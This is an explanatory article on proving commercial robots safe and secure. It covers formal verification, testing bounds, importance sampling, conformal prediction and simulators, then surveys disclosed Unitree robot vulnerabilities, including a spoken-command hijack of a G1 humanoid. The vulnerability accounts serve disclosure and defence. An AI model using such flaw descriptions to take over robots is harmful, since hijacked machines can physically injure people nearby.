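# Provable Safety and Provable Security for Commercial Robots

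## What does it mean to prove that a robot is safe or secure?

A commercial robot is provably safe, in the strict sense, when someone has proved mathematically that it cannot cause certain harms as long as certain assumptions hold. It is provably secure when the same kind of proof shows that outsiders cannot interfere with it in certain ways. Railway and aircraft engineers have used such proofs for decades on signalling and flight software. Robots are harder to prove safe or secure because many of the newer ones run on neural networks, which learn their behaviour from training data, so no engineer has written down what they will do in each situation. These machines are usually called physical AI, a term that covers robots, vehicles and other machines in which learned models choose at least some of the physical actions. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes their operation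 as a loop. Sensors measure the body and its surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller turns the action into motor commands, and new measurements show the physical effect.

### One robot and one command

Pixel, a research robot from Carnegie Mellon University, is a convenient example. It has a wheeled base, a vertical lift, a jointed torso, a movable head and two arms that end in grippers, and its parts cost less than $15,000 (Tao, Liu et al., *Pixel*, 2026). Its training tasks include fetching a snack from a drawer and handing it to the person who asked.

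Suppose that person is sitting on a sofa and speaks the request aloud. A vision-language model, a large neural network that handles images and text, breaks the request into skills the robot has learned and presents the plan for approval. For each skill, it sends a short fixed instruction to the learned policy, a separate neural network that turns sensor readings and instructions into robot actions. The policy takes the instruction and the current images from three cameras, one on the head and one on each wrist. It outputs an "action chunk", a short series of future positions for the head and the two grippers, and how wide each gripper should open.

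A motion controller, conventional engineered software, then works out how the base, lift, torso and arms must move together to reach those positions. It updates the joint targets 200 times a second. A simple formula converts these targets into a torque for each motor in the upper body. The further a joint is from its target, the harder its motor pushes, with corrections for speed and gravity. The grippers can close with a force of more than 90 newtons, about the weight of a nine-kilogram object. An onboard laptop runs the policy and the motion controller, a second small computer drives the wheels and the lift, and a wired network connects the two. A Wi-Fi access point lets an operator take over with virtual-reality controllers.

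Some parts of this chain support firm claims and others do not. The lift uses a lead screw that holds its position when the power fails, so the claim that the torso will not drop in a power cut depends on a mechanism that anyone can inspect. The motion controller steers the limbs away from one another, but only as a soft constraint balanced against other objectives, which makes a collision between the two arms less likely but does not rule it out. The policy's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers.

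Pixel's policy is a modest relative of the vision-language-action model (VLA), a large learned policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs motions. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) calls VLAs the leading approach to robotic manipulation. It reports that each call to the network typically yields 10 to 50 future actions, and that one well-known model, π0, runs about twice a second. In the half-second between calls, the robot carries out motions computed from older images, while a person walking past can cover some 70 centimetres. Large companies now develop such models as products. Google DeepMind introduced its newest in November 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable VLA.

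### Safety and security, testing and proof

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm by the robot, whatever the cause. Security is resistance to people who try to read, alter or command the robot without permission. If a blurred camera image leads Pixel to drive a gripper into the face of the person on the sofa, safety has failed without any attacker. A stranger who gets onto the robot's network and copies pictures of the living room has breached its security without hurting anyone. A stranger who instead sent false operator commands to the arms could cause both failures at once. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrate on physical safety, while cybersecurity is a less frequent topic.

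A claim about safety or security can be supported by testing or by proof. Testing means running the robot in some cases and recording what happens. Tao and colleagues generally ran each policy 20 times, spread over four randomized arrangements of the task. They report average progress of 78.7% for the group of three tasks that includes the snack. This is useful evidence about those arrangements, and it supports a guess about similar ones.

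A proof starts from a model, which is a mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings, and shows that a statement holds in every case the model contains, even if there are infinitely many. Formal verification means proving that a model meets its specification, usually with a computer checking each step. A specification is a precise, checkable statement of what the system must or must never do. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) compares verification with testing on a driving robot. A test runs one version of the software with one top speed, say 2 metres per second, whereas a proof can leave the top speed as a symbol and cover every speed up to any chosen maximum. According to the paper, tests "discover the presence of bugs, but cannot show their absence". Verification can show that the model has no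 bugs, but it cannot show that the model is realistic. That weakness is as serious as the one in testing, and much easier to overlook in sales material.

### The form of every proof claim

Any claim to have proved something about a robot has the same form, whether or not the person making it spells it out:

*System S, in environment model E, under assumptions A, meets specification P.*

For Pixel, S might be the motion controller alone or the whole machine. E might be a flat floor with people and furniture, A might include a limit on how fast people move, and P might be that no part of the robot touches a person at more than a stated speed.

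The assumptions connect the mathematics to the real robot. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) expresses this as a rule of inference. If the model, together with the data used to design it, satisfies a guarantee, and the assumptions hold for this particular robot in this particular place, then the real robot satisfies the corresponding real-world guarantee. If an assumption fails, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the robot. The paper collects 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 research papers on machines that combine software with physical parts. Those papers often left their assumptions about sensing and perception vague, and seldom stated their assumptions about neural networks. For a robot like Pixel, which uses a neural network to act on camera images, these assumptions matter most.

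A worked example shows how much depends on A and P. Mitsch and colleagues modelled a robot driving on a flat floor and checked their proofs with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion. In their first theorem the assumption is that obstacles never move, and the specification is that the robot never touches one. The controller may brake at any time, but it may accelerate only if the nearest obstacle is further away than

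v²/2b + (a/b + 1)(aε²/2 + εv)

where v is the current speed, b the braking power, a the maximum acceleration and ε the longest possible delay between two control decisions. The first term is the ordinary braking distance. The second allows for the robot speeding up throughout the delay and then having to shed the extra speed. With a speed of 1 metre per second, braking of 2 metres per second squared, acceleration of 1 and a delay of a tenth of a second, the result is 0.41 metres.

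The first theorem doesn't apply if a person walks into the room, because it assumes that obstacles stay still. The second theorem assumes that obstacles may move in any direction at speeds up to a known limit V. The robot must then add the distance an obstacle could cover while the robot is stopping, which is V(ε + (v + aε)/b). With the same numbers, stopping takes 0.65 seconds. If V is a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, the required distance grows from 0.41 to 1.38 metres. A child running at 3 metres per second covers 1.95 metres in that time and so can reach the robot while it is still moving. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the child is moving faster than the assumed limit.

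The specification has also changed. No controller can guarantee that a robot will never touch a moving obstacle, since anyone can walk into a parked machine. The second theorem therefore establishes only that the robot does not collide *while it is driving*, a property called passive safety. A robot can satisfy this property even if it stops in front of a forklift that has no room to brake. Mitsch and colleagues also prove a stronger property, which requires the robot to leave others room to brake, but the proof requires assumptions about the others' brakes and reaction times. A manufacturer could describe any of these robots as "provably collision-free". None of the theorems would cover Pixel's arms, because the model is of an armless vehicle moving on a plane.

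What a proof establishes also depends on what S includes. *Safe-ROS* (2025) presents an autonomous inspection robot and a formal proof that the robot's safety function, a separate component, meets its written requirements. The proof does not cover functions such as image processing and path planning, because the verification tool could not represent probabilities. No one had formally verified the underlying operating system either, so the proof does not establish that the robot as a whole is safe. Everything a proof assumes, including the hardware, the physical model and the specification itself, is its trusted base.

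### A guarantee for every case, or for a rate

The theorems about the driving robot are deterministic guarantees. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines a scenario as a sequence of events that the robot might go through, and a deterministic guarantee as a proof that S is safe in every scenario s in E. If f(s) = 1 when a scenario ends in a failure and f(s) = 0 when it does not, the guarantee is that f(s) = 0 for every s in E.

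A probabilistic guarantee bounds how often failures happen. It assumes a probability distribution over scenarios, in which a clear hallway may be common and a toddler behind a curtain rare. The guarantee is a proof that the failure rate, which is the expected value of f(s) over this distribution, is below a threshold θ. A proof based on a sample of scenarios also needs a confidence level, because the sample may be unrepresentative.

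He and his colleagues quote thresholds of one failure per billion flight hours for aircraft and one per 10,000 items for robots that handle goods. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. The one-in-10,000 threshold is stricter than that, but less strict than it may sound, because a robot that just met it while handling 10,000 items a day would still fail about once a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether a failure means a dropped bag of crisps or a broken wrist, which again depends on the specification.

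The probabilistic form is easier to satisfy, and He and colleagues argue that it is the more practical goal for robots in complicated surroundings. Unlike the deterministic form, it assumes that the distribution in the proof matches the situations the robot will actually meet. That assumption fails if a robot is assessed on office scenarios and then sold to families with small children. Deliberate attack is a separate problem. A failure that occurs by chance once in a million runs may be acceptable, but an attacker who knows how to trigger it can cause it on the first run. The framework from He and colleagues allows for worst-case human behaviour but does not cover hacking.

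### Three uses of the word "provable"

The strictest sense of "prove" is the one above, a proof that a computer has checked step by step. The check removes most of the worry about mistakes in the reasoning, but it doesn't catch wrong assumptions.

Cryptographers use "provable security" differently, to mean a reduction, which is a proof that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a hard problem. In Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme, the public key is a large number N, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message x, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after division by N. Suppose an attacker had a program that could reverse this step by finding square roots. The attacker could pick a random number r, encrypt it, and run the program on the result to get some root s. About half the time, s differs from both r and −r (up to multiples of N), and then the greatest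 common divisor of r − s and N is one of the secret primes. So a program that breaks the scheme can also factor N. If factoring large numbers is infeasible, no practical program of this kind exists. This conclusion is conditional because nobody has proved that factoring is hard. It also covers only the encryption scheme, so a robot using a provably secure cipher could still have an unlocked service port.

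In commerce, "proven" and "provable" are often used more loosely to mean that a company can produce documents, test records or a certificate from an assessor. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), for example, Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit argues that trust should come from a robot maker showing how it learns continuously from failures and unexpected situations. Such evidence may be valuable, but it contains no theorem and does not rule out any particular accident. What a regulator or court would accept as evidence is a separate question.

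### Where the demand comes from

For most of the history of industrial robots, the safety claim was that nobody is inside the fence while the machine has power. The fence and a switch on its gate supported that claim, and the robot's software hardly mattered. Most robots in use are still of this older kind. Rachman and colleagues estimate that there are around 5 million single-purpose industrial units, compared with about 82,000 humanoids projected to ship in 2026.

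Fences around robots are starting to disappear. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier versions of Digit, a warehouse humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, had to work behind physical barriers. Agility intends the new Digit 5 to work near people without them. Sensors and AI algorithms detect a nearby person, and a software-based safety mechanism responds, for example by making the robot stop or sit down. Agility has a commercial motive, since a customer cannot build a plexiglass enclosure around each of 150 robots. The safety claim, which used to rest on a physical barrier, now rests largely on sensors and software. Koetsier reports that safety standards for humanoids without fences are nowhere near ready.

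Learned policies make safety harder to prove because their commercial appeal is that they act in situations nobody listed in advance. An engineer can check every state of a gate switch, but not every state of a family kitchen. Gao and colleagues also note that a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes.

*Two Ways to Break a Robot*, an essay published in July 2026 by the investment firm Activant Capital, names "provable security" as one of four traits of a durable robotics business, along with proprietary data, recurring revenue and a low risk of becoming a commodity. It adds that in physical AI this "is the same as provable safety", because someone who breaches a robot gains control of a moving body. Its opening example is a demonstration in Shanghai in late 2025, where security researchers took over a Unitree G1 humanoid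 with a spoken command and it struck a mannequin on the head.

This essay gives an investor's view of what will make companies valuable. It does not define proof, name a model, give a specification or settle which meaning of "provable" it intends. That meaning matters because a cryptographer's reduction assumes that the key is secret, so it would not have excluded a flaw that Activant describes in several Unitree models, whose affected units all shared one hard-coded key. The essay also calls the behaviour of a generalizing robot inherently "unverifiable", since one can watch what it does but cannot enumerate what it will do. If that is right, provable security in the strict sense could apply only to parts of the robot, such as the software around the learned policy or a limit on how the arms may move, and a buyer would need to know which parts and under which assumptions.

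## How much can testing establish about rare accidents?

A robot maker that cannot prove a learned policy safe in every case can still run the robot for a long time, count its failures, and use a simple statistical calculation to put an upper limit on the failure rate. This works well for failures that happen every few hundred hours. But for an accident that happens once in millions of hours, most makers cannot finish enough testing before the product changes.

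### The bound from failure-free hours

Suppose a robot fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that a failure in one hour makes a failure in another hour neither more nor less likely. The chance of n hours without any failure is then e^(−λn), which shrinks quickly as λ grows. Setting this chance to 5% gives λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. After n clean hours, therefore,

λ < 3/n, with 95% confidence.

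The confidence level means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a run with no accidents would occur less than one time in twenty. The same reasoning applies to repeated trials of a task. Pixel's developers usually gave each policy 20 trials, and 20 successes out of 20 would show only that the policy fails less than about 14% of the time.

If one failure occurs, the bound is the rate λ at which the probability of at most one failure is 5%. Solving (1 + λn)e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn ≈ 4.74. A single failure therefore raises the bound by 58%, or requires a test 58% longer to establish the same bound. The table applies both bounds to a fleet of 1,000 robots that run day and night, collecting 24,000 hours a day.

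| Rate to establish | Hours with no failure | Time for the fleet | Hours with one failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 125 days | 4.74 million | 198 days |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3.4 years | 47.4 million | 5.4 years |
| 1 per billion hours (aviation) | 3 billion | 342 years | 4.74 billion | 541 years |

The maker has to fix the length of the test in advance. Suppose it tests for 3 million hours and passes the robot if there are no failures, but after one failure extends the test to 4.74 million hours and passes the robot if there are no more. A robot whose true rate is exactly one failure per million hours would pass this two-step test 7.6% of the time, although it would pass either fixed-length test only 5% of the time.

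Even if the robots pass, accidents across a fleet may not be rare. At one failure per million hours, this fleet would have an accident about every six weeks, and a fleet of 100,000 robots would have more than two a day.

In a 2016 report, RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether test-driving is a practical way to assess self-driving cars. Many people die on American roads, but Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so the death rate per mile is low. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, showing with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles takes 275 million miles (3 divided by the rate) without a fatal crash.

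### What makes the number void

The bound holds only if the robot, its surroundings and the way people use it stay the same during and after the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls this "invariance of everything". The writer still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that lacks enough evidence even under these ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic. The writer also studies how much driving adds to the confidence a developer already had from design work. This is a fairer question, since nobody builds a vehicle without precautions.

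Software updates break the invariance most often. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports on a VLA that was trained further on 100 expert demonstrations of putting a banana on a plate, from randomly chosen starting positions. Its estimated failure rate on the real arm rose from 11.15% to 18.05%. With only 50 trials, the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, but the same kind of update also raised failures from 14.4% to 20.7% over 1,000 simulated episodes on other tasks. Hours collected before an update are therefore evidence about the earlier version of the robot, not the updated one. The fleet above would have to run unchanged for more than three years to establish a failure rate of one per ten million hours.

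A new kind of home has a similar effect. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) set up a published version of the policy π0 on their own robot arm. The policy was the same as in its developers' laboratory, but it did not succeed once in preliminary tests, so they trained it further on 20 demonstrations.

Trials may also depend on one another. A thousand robots that run the same network share its mistakes, so if one of them misjudges a glass door, the others probably will too. He, Tian and colleagues show that the variance of an average of N quantities with average correlation ρ is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. They apply this formula to training examples, but the algebra is the same for test results. If outcomes in 1,000 homes have an average correlation of just 0.01, they carry about as much information as outcomes in 91 independent homes,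 and adding more homes would never raise that figure above 100.

The bound also no longer holds under deliberate attack. It averages over situations that arise by chance, but an attacker can create the rare situation that causes an accident, and can do so for every robot that runs the same software.

### The case for a proved failure rate

He et al. (2025), who make the main case for probabilistic guarantees, accept that neither complete proof nor ordinary testing will work for robots in complicated surroundings. One reason is the "curse of dimensionality", meaning that the number of possible scenarios grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. A kitchen described by 20 features with ten values each has 10²⁰ versions. The other is the "curse of rarity". Systems that can kill people often need a failure rate below one in a million, so nearly all the data collected contain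 no failure and are little help in predicting one.

They propose proving a limit on the failure rate and then lowering it step by step. Besides the aviation threshold, they cite a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population" for self-driving cars, which half the respondents in a survey found acceptable. They give no time period for this figure, so converting it into test hours would require assuming one.

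They describe two routes to such a bound. The first uses an intermediate model, a simplified mathematical representation of the robot and its surroundings, such as a set of states that the robot should never leave or a network of states with a probability for each transition. Engineers then sample scenarios and check them against the model. If a condition fixed in advance holds in all N samples, the chance that it fails in a new one is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, the same bound as for the fleet. They acknowledge that this route needs explicit assumptions about disturbances and motion, which are hard to get right in a complicated place. To cover every unusual case, the model must also treat many harmless states as dangerous, and the resulting bound can be too loose to be useful.

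The second route, which the paper prefers, applies statistics directly to the robot's behaviour. Besides simple counting, the paper discusses extreme value theory, which extrapolates from near misses to accidents. For example, one can record the seconds between one vehicle leaving a spot on the road and another arriving there. A crash corresponds to a gap below zero, so a curve fitted to the smallest observed gaps gives an estimate of the crash rate even if no crash has occurred. The paper acknowledges that real data may not meet the theory's assumptions and that errors in fitting the curve carry over to the estimate.

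Their full framework combines formal proof, which shows that no failure occurs in some region of scenarios, with sampling, which bounds the failure rate outside it. Suppose the proof covers 99% of operating time. Keeping the overall rate to one failure per million hours then requires at most one failure per 10,000 hours in the remaining 1%, and 30,000 hours without a failure are enough to show that. This saves testing time only if engineers can stage the remaining situations, since a fleet in normal use would need 3 million hours to encounter 30,000 hours of them.

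For the sampled part, He and colleagues require the measured failure rate plus three errors to stay below the threshold. The errors come from having a limited number of samples, from sampling the wrong mix of scenarios, and from the robot behaving differently in the test than in use. Running more trials reduces only the error from limited samples. If a test set-up misses one real failure in every 100,000 scenarios, that alone adds 10⁻⁵ to the sum, ten times a threshold of one in a million. The paper, a research agenda, suggests ways to estimate the errors but leaves tight bounds on them to future research and does not complete the calculation for any actual robot.

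### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling, which He and colleagues recommend against the curse of rarity, means testing dangerous situations more often than they naturally occur and correcting the results afterwards. Suppose a toddler stands behind a curtain in one of every 10,000 episodes of a household task. A tester stages 1,000 episodes and puts a toddler-sized dummy behind the curtain in half of them. Each episode with the dummy gets a weight equal to its natural frequency divided by its test frequency, or 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If the robot hits the dummy ten times and has no other failures, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.0002/1,000, or two per million episodes. Ordinary testing would show one such failure every 500,000 episodes on average.

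He, Tian and colleagues used the method on a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, walking over bumps and hollows. They trained a small network to predict which terrain would make the robot fall or get stuck, chose that terrain more often, and weighted the results to correct for this. From about 120,000 runs of each controller, they estimated that their improved version cut the failure rate from 3.58 to 1.47 per 10,000 runs. With uniform sampling, the old controller would have failed about 43 times in that many runs. The biased sample contained 681 cases where the old controller failed and the new one succeeded. It also contained 335 where the new controller failed and the old one succeeded, so a robot that is safer on average can still be more dangerous in particular places.

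Their real-robot figures are much less certain. On the banana task, the best version had an estimated failure rate of 3.72%, with a 95% interval from 1.31% to 6.63%. The weights were so uneven that the 50 trials gave only about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. He, Tian and colleagues write that the results are not a safety certification for places with people in them.

The method assumes that the tester knows how often each situation occurs naturally and that the test includes every situation in which the robot can fail. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives a mathematical example with three separate failure regions. A sampling procedure that adapts to the failures it has already found can easily miss the third region, and its estimate is then wrong. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*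 (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without safeguards, rare situations with very large weights can make the variance of the estimate infinite, and that even a finite variance does not guarantee a stable answer from a limited number of runs.

An estimate is also weaker than a guaranteed upper limit. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive such a limit. They draw a share α of the tests from the suspected danger zone and the rest from the natural distribution, so that no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure rate is then below

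Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where N is the number of tests, Z is the weighted average of the failures and V is the variance of the weighted results. In a simulated braking example, this limit approached the true rate of 0.845% much faster than a limit from ordinary sampling. In a simulated drone example the suspected danger zone missed some of the failures, and the gain was small. After a million runs the limit was 1.38%, against 1.43% from ordinary sampling and a true rate of about 1.37%.

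For very rare accidents, the last term of the formula dominates. With half the tests drawn from the danger zone and 95% confidence, it comes to about 17/N even if no test fails, so bounding the accident rate at one in a million with this formula takes about 17 million runs without a failure. Plain counting takes 3 million. The toddler example shows why importance sampling doesn't easily reduce the number of tests. The tester saw no failures in 500 episodes without a toddler, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6% in ordinary episodes. Importance sampling measures known dangers efficiently, but it can rule out unknown ones with few tests only if some other argument, such as a proof, shows that they cannot exist.

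### Error bounds from held-out data

Conformal prediction attaches an error margin to the output of any predictor, including a neural network that nobody understands. Engineers run the predictor on held-out cases with known outcomes, record the errors, and use a quantile of those errors as the margin for later predictions. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, describes this procedure.

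Suppose a network predicts where a person's hand will be in half a second. Engineers test it on 99 recordings that were not used to train it and sort the 99 errors by size. If the 90th smallest is 6 centimetres, they draw a circle of that radius around every later prediction. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which would put the hand inside the circle. This holds however the network works, provided the new case is *exchangeable* with the old ones, which means that mixing them up would make no statistical difference. A margin that fails only once in a million times would require at least 999,999 test cases.

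Robot researchers mostly use conformal prediction to trigger alarms. In SAFE, a small network reads the internal activity of a VLA at each moment and outputs a risk score. Conformal prediction uses the scores from held-out successful runs to set a threshold that varies over the course of the task, and a score above it triggers the alarm. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets its threshold the same way, using successful runs on familiar tasks, and then tests it on unfamiliar ones. A threshold calibrated on successful runs limits how often the alarm interrupts a run that would have gone well, but it provides no guarantee about how many failures the alarm will miss, which matters more to people near the robot.

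Rajaprakash and colleagues tested SAFE on a real arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting, so that the calibration data no longer matched the conditions. They scored it by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. SAFE scored 0.41 with the policy π0, averaged over a range of thresholds. They then added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data, and the score rose to 0.54. An alarm that went off on every run would have scored 0.73, because most runs failed. With a second policy, π0-FAST, the improved method scored 0.81, slightly above the constant alarm's 0.77. The added data improved the alarm in these experiments but did not restore the guarantee, because Rajaprakash and colleagues do not assume that the altered runs are exchangeable with the original ones.

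### Whether simulated trials can count

When real-world testing is too slow, simulated testing might replace it. Conventional simulators compute the physics of hand-built scenes. A newer alternative is the learned world model, a neural network that takes camera images and a series of robot actions and generates a video of what would happen next.

These models have become good at comparing policies. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) checked Google DeepMind's video model against more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies. The model ranked the policies accurately and correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would harm performance most, a changed background less, and distracting toys least. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 for six policies in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026)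 and 0.95 for three policies on four tasks in *ProWorld* (2026).

Predicted success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong, because adding a fixed amount to every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. Choromanski and colleagues found that their model consistently predicted success rates below the real ones. Other models make the dangerous error of showing success when the robot fails, such as a gripper lifting a cup that it actually missed. *ProWorld* calls this "interaction hallucination". *MiraBench* (2026) altered tasks so that they should fail, but the generated videos still showed success in 60% of cases for one model, 38% for another and none for a third, with about 30 videos per model. *BridgeV2W* (2026) reports that generated videos showed successful grasps after small deviations that made the real robot fail.

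With better training, *DreamTrue* (2026) cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator. That may be accurate enough to choose between two policies, but an error of 7 percentage points is 70,000 times a failure rate of one in a million. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a new policy that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

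Simulators are more reliable for finding failures than for ruling them out. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes containing hazards and looked for unsafe behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand beside the block. When told to close a laptop, it did so with a pair of scissors still inside. Both failures also occurred on the real robot when the team rebuilt the scenes with real props. Reproducing a failure this way confirms it, even if the simulator is generally inaccurate. An absence of failures in simulation has no such confirmation. The videos in this study also lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared in them from nowhere.

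Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, offer a valid way to combine real and simulated trials. They run some trials both in reality and in simulation, average the differences, and use that average to correct the result of many further simulations. With 60 paired trials and 700 additional simulations, the width of the 90% confidence interval for a policy's average score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone would have needed to reach the same width. The gain is limited because further simulations don't reduce the uncertainty in the correction. There was no gain on a set of tasks where simulated and real results were uncorrelated.

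The same limit applies to rare accidents. To show that a simulator misses fewer than one real failure in a million trials, testers would have to run about 3 million trials in both the simulator and the real world and find no real failure that the simulator missed.

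## Can a robot's software be proved secure against attackers?

Some of a robot's software can be proved secure. Programmers have proved that a small operating-system kernel isolates the programs running on it from one another, and in one American military project this isolation stopped professional hackers from getting beyond a helicopter's camera software. Such a proof covers conventional software but not the learned policy, and it rules out only the attacks that its specification describes. Its usefulness to a robot maker depends on the kinds of flaws that real robots have.

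### Flaws in robots on sale

Many of the published flaws concern Unitree, a Chinese company that sells four-legged and humanoid robots. Researchers concentrate on its robots mainly because they are affordable and easy to get, according to Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics. The long list of Unitree flaws is therefore weak evidence that its competitors' robots are more secure.

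In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre showed that anyone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of four Unitree models, the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that all the robots used the same built-in encryption key, which Makris had already made public. To show that it was allowed to connect, a phone only had to send a fixed word encrypted with that key. The robot then ran the Wi-Fi settings it received as a system command, without checking them and with full rights over its computer. A hijacked robot could attack others nearby in the same way. All four models were vulnerable because their software comes from one codebase, as NIST (2025), the American standards institute, notes in its vulnerability database.

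The researchers had contacted Unitree in May. According to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), the company indicated in July that a fix might take years. It then stopped replying. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not fixed the command flaw.

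Three more flaws followed in February 2026. The Go2 accepted internal control messages without checking who had sent them, and NIST's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) records that a command planted this way survives a restart. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22179* describes a failure to check where data came from, which let a malicious program from the app's community marketplace run any code on a robot that imported it. The notice advised owners to avoid untrusted programs until a patch was available. The third flaw let attackers obtain the key material that protected updates to the firmware, the robot's built-in software, so they could alter an update and the robot would still accept it. This appeared to affect everything Unitree then sold, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026). AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) gives Unitree's past hostility to such reports as the reason the finders did not warn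 the company first.

In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to take over a G1 EDU, the research and teaching version of the humanoid. One combined unauthenticated messages, a key that any program on the robot could read, and an upload function with a path traversal flaw, which let it write files outside its own folder. The other relied on a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold and overwrites other memory. It also needed a mistake in Unitree's cloud service, which would give any account holder the key to any G1 without checking who owned the robot.

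Unitree responded much better this time. It added the ownership check within about two months of the report and paid a $5,000 bounty. Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal, according to Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026). The robot's own software took longer to fix. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm any fixed version (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). In October, OffSeq listed another command injection flaw in the Go2, the same class of flaw as in September 2025, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10 (*CVE-2026-115995*, 2026).

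Other makers have similar problems. Modern Robotics describes a public database of robot flaws launched in December 2026. Of its 255 robot-specific records, 167 concern flaws that an attacker can use over a network without logging in or needing the owner to do anything. Only 127 have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software.

### Which flaws a proof would exclude

Proofs could have ruled out every class of flaw on this list, but each class needs its own specification, and some need a proof about something other than the robot.

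| Flaw class | Specification that excludes it | What the proof has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | The program never writes outside the memory reserved for the data | The program |
| Path traversal | Every uploaded file stays inside its own folder | The upload function and the file system |
| Command injection | The robot stores or compares outside input but never runs it | The program and every script it calls |
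| Missing or trivial authentication | The robot obeys a message only if an authorized sender produced it | The protocol and every route into the robot |
| Altered updates | The robot installs only software that the maker has signed | The update program and the signature scheme |
| Malicious marketplace program | An imported program can use only a fixed list of harmless functions | The part of the robot that runs such programs |
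| Shared key | Each robot has its own random key, which nobody can learn from another robot | The factory's procedure for issuing keys |
| Missing ownership check | The cloud gives a robot's key only to the robot's owner | The cloud service |

The buffer overflow is the easiest case because the specification is the same for every program, whatever the robot is for. Languages such as Rust prevent most overflows automatically, with much less work than a full proof, but the programmer then depends on the compiler being correct. Modern Robotics reports that Anthropic's Claude models recently found flaws in the Rust compiler's safety checks.

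Ruling out command injection takes more thought because the specification has to distinguish data from commands. Programmers usually make this distinction in a parser, the routine that turns raw input into a form the program can use. A verified parser comes with a proof that it handles every input correctly, including inputs an attacker designed to make it fail.

Unitree's code may well have met the specification "accept the connection if the decrypted message is the expected word", so an engineer could have proved the trivial handshake correct by that standard. A useful specification would require that whenever the robot accepts a connection as coming from its owner's phone, that phone really did start the connection. To prove this, the engineer also has to state what an attacker can do, such as listen to radio traffic, send any message, and buy a robot and take it apart. The proof then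 fails, because the attacker can read the shared key out of the purchased robot. This failure is useful because it exposes the design error before the product ships.

Even a perfect proof of all the code on the G1 would not have caught the missing ownership check, because the mistake was on Unitree's servers. Shark's robot vacuums had a similar problem. An attacker could use a digital certificate taken from one vacuum to send commands to others, and SharkNinja fixed this entirely in its cloud service. A proof that a robot is secure therefore has to cover any cloud service that can control the robot.

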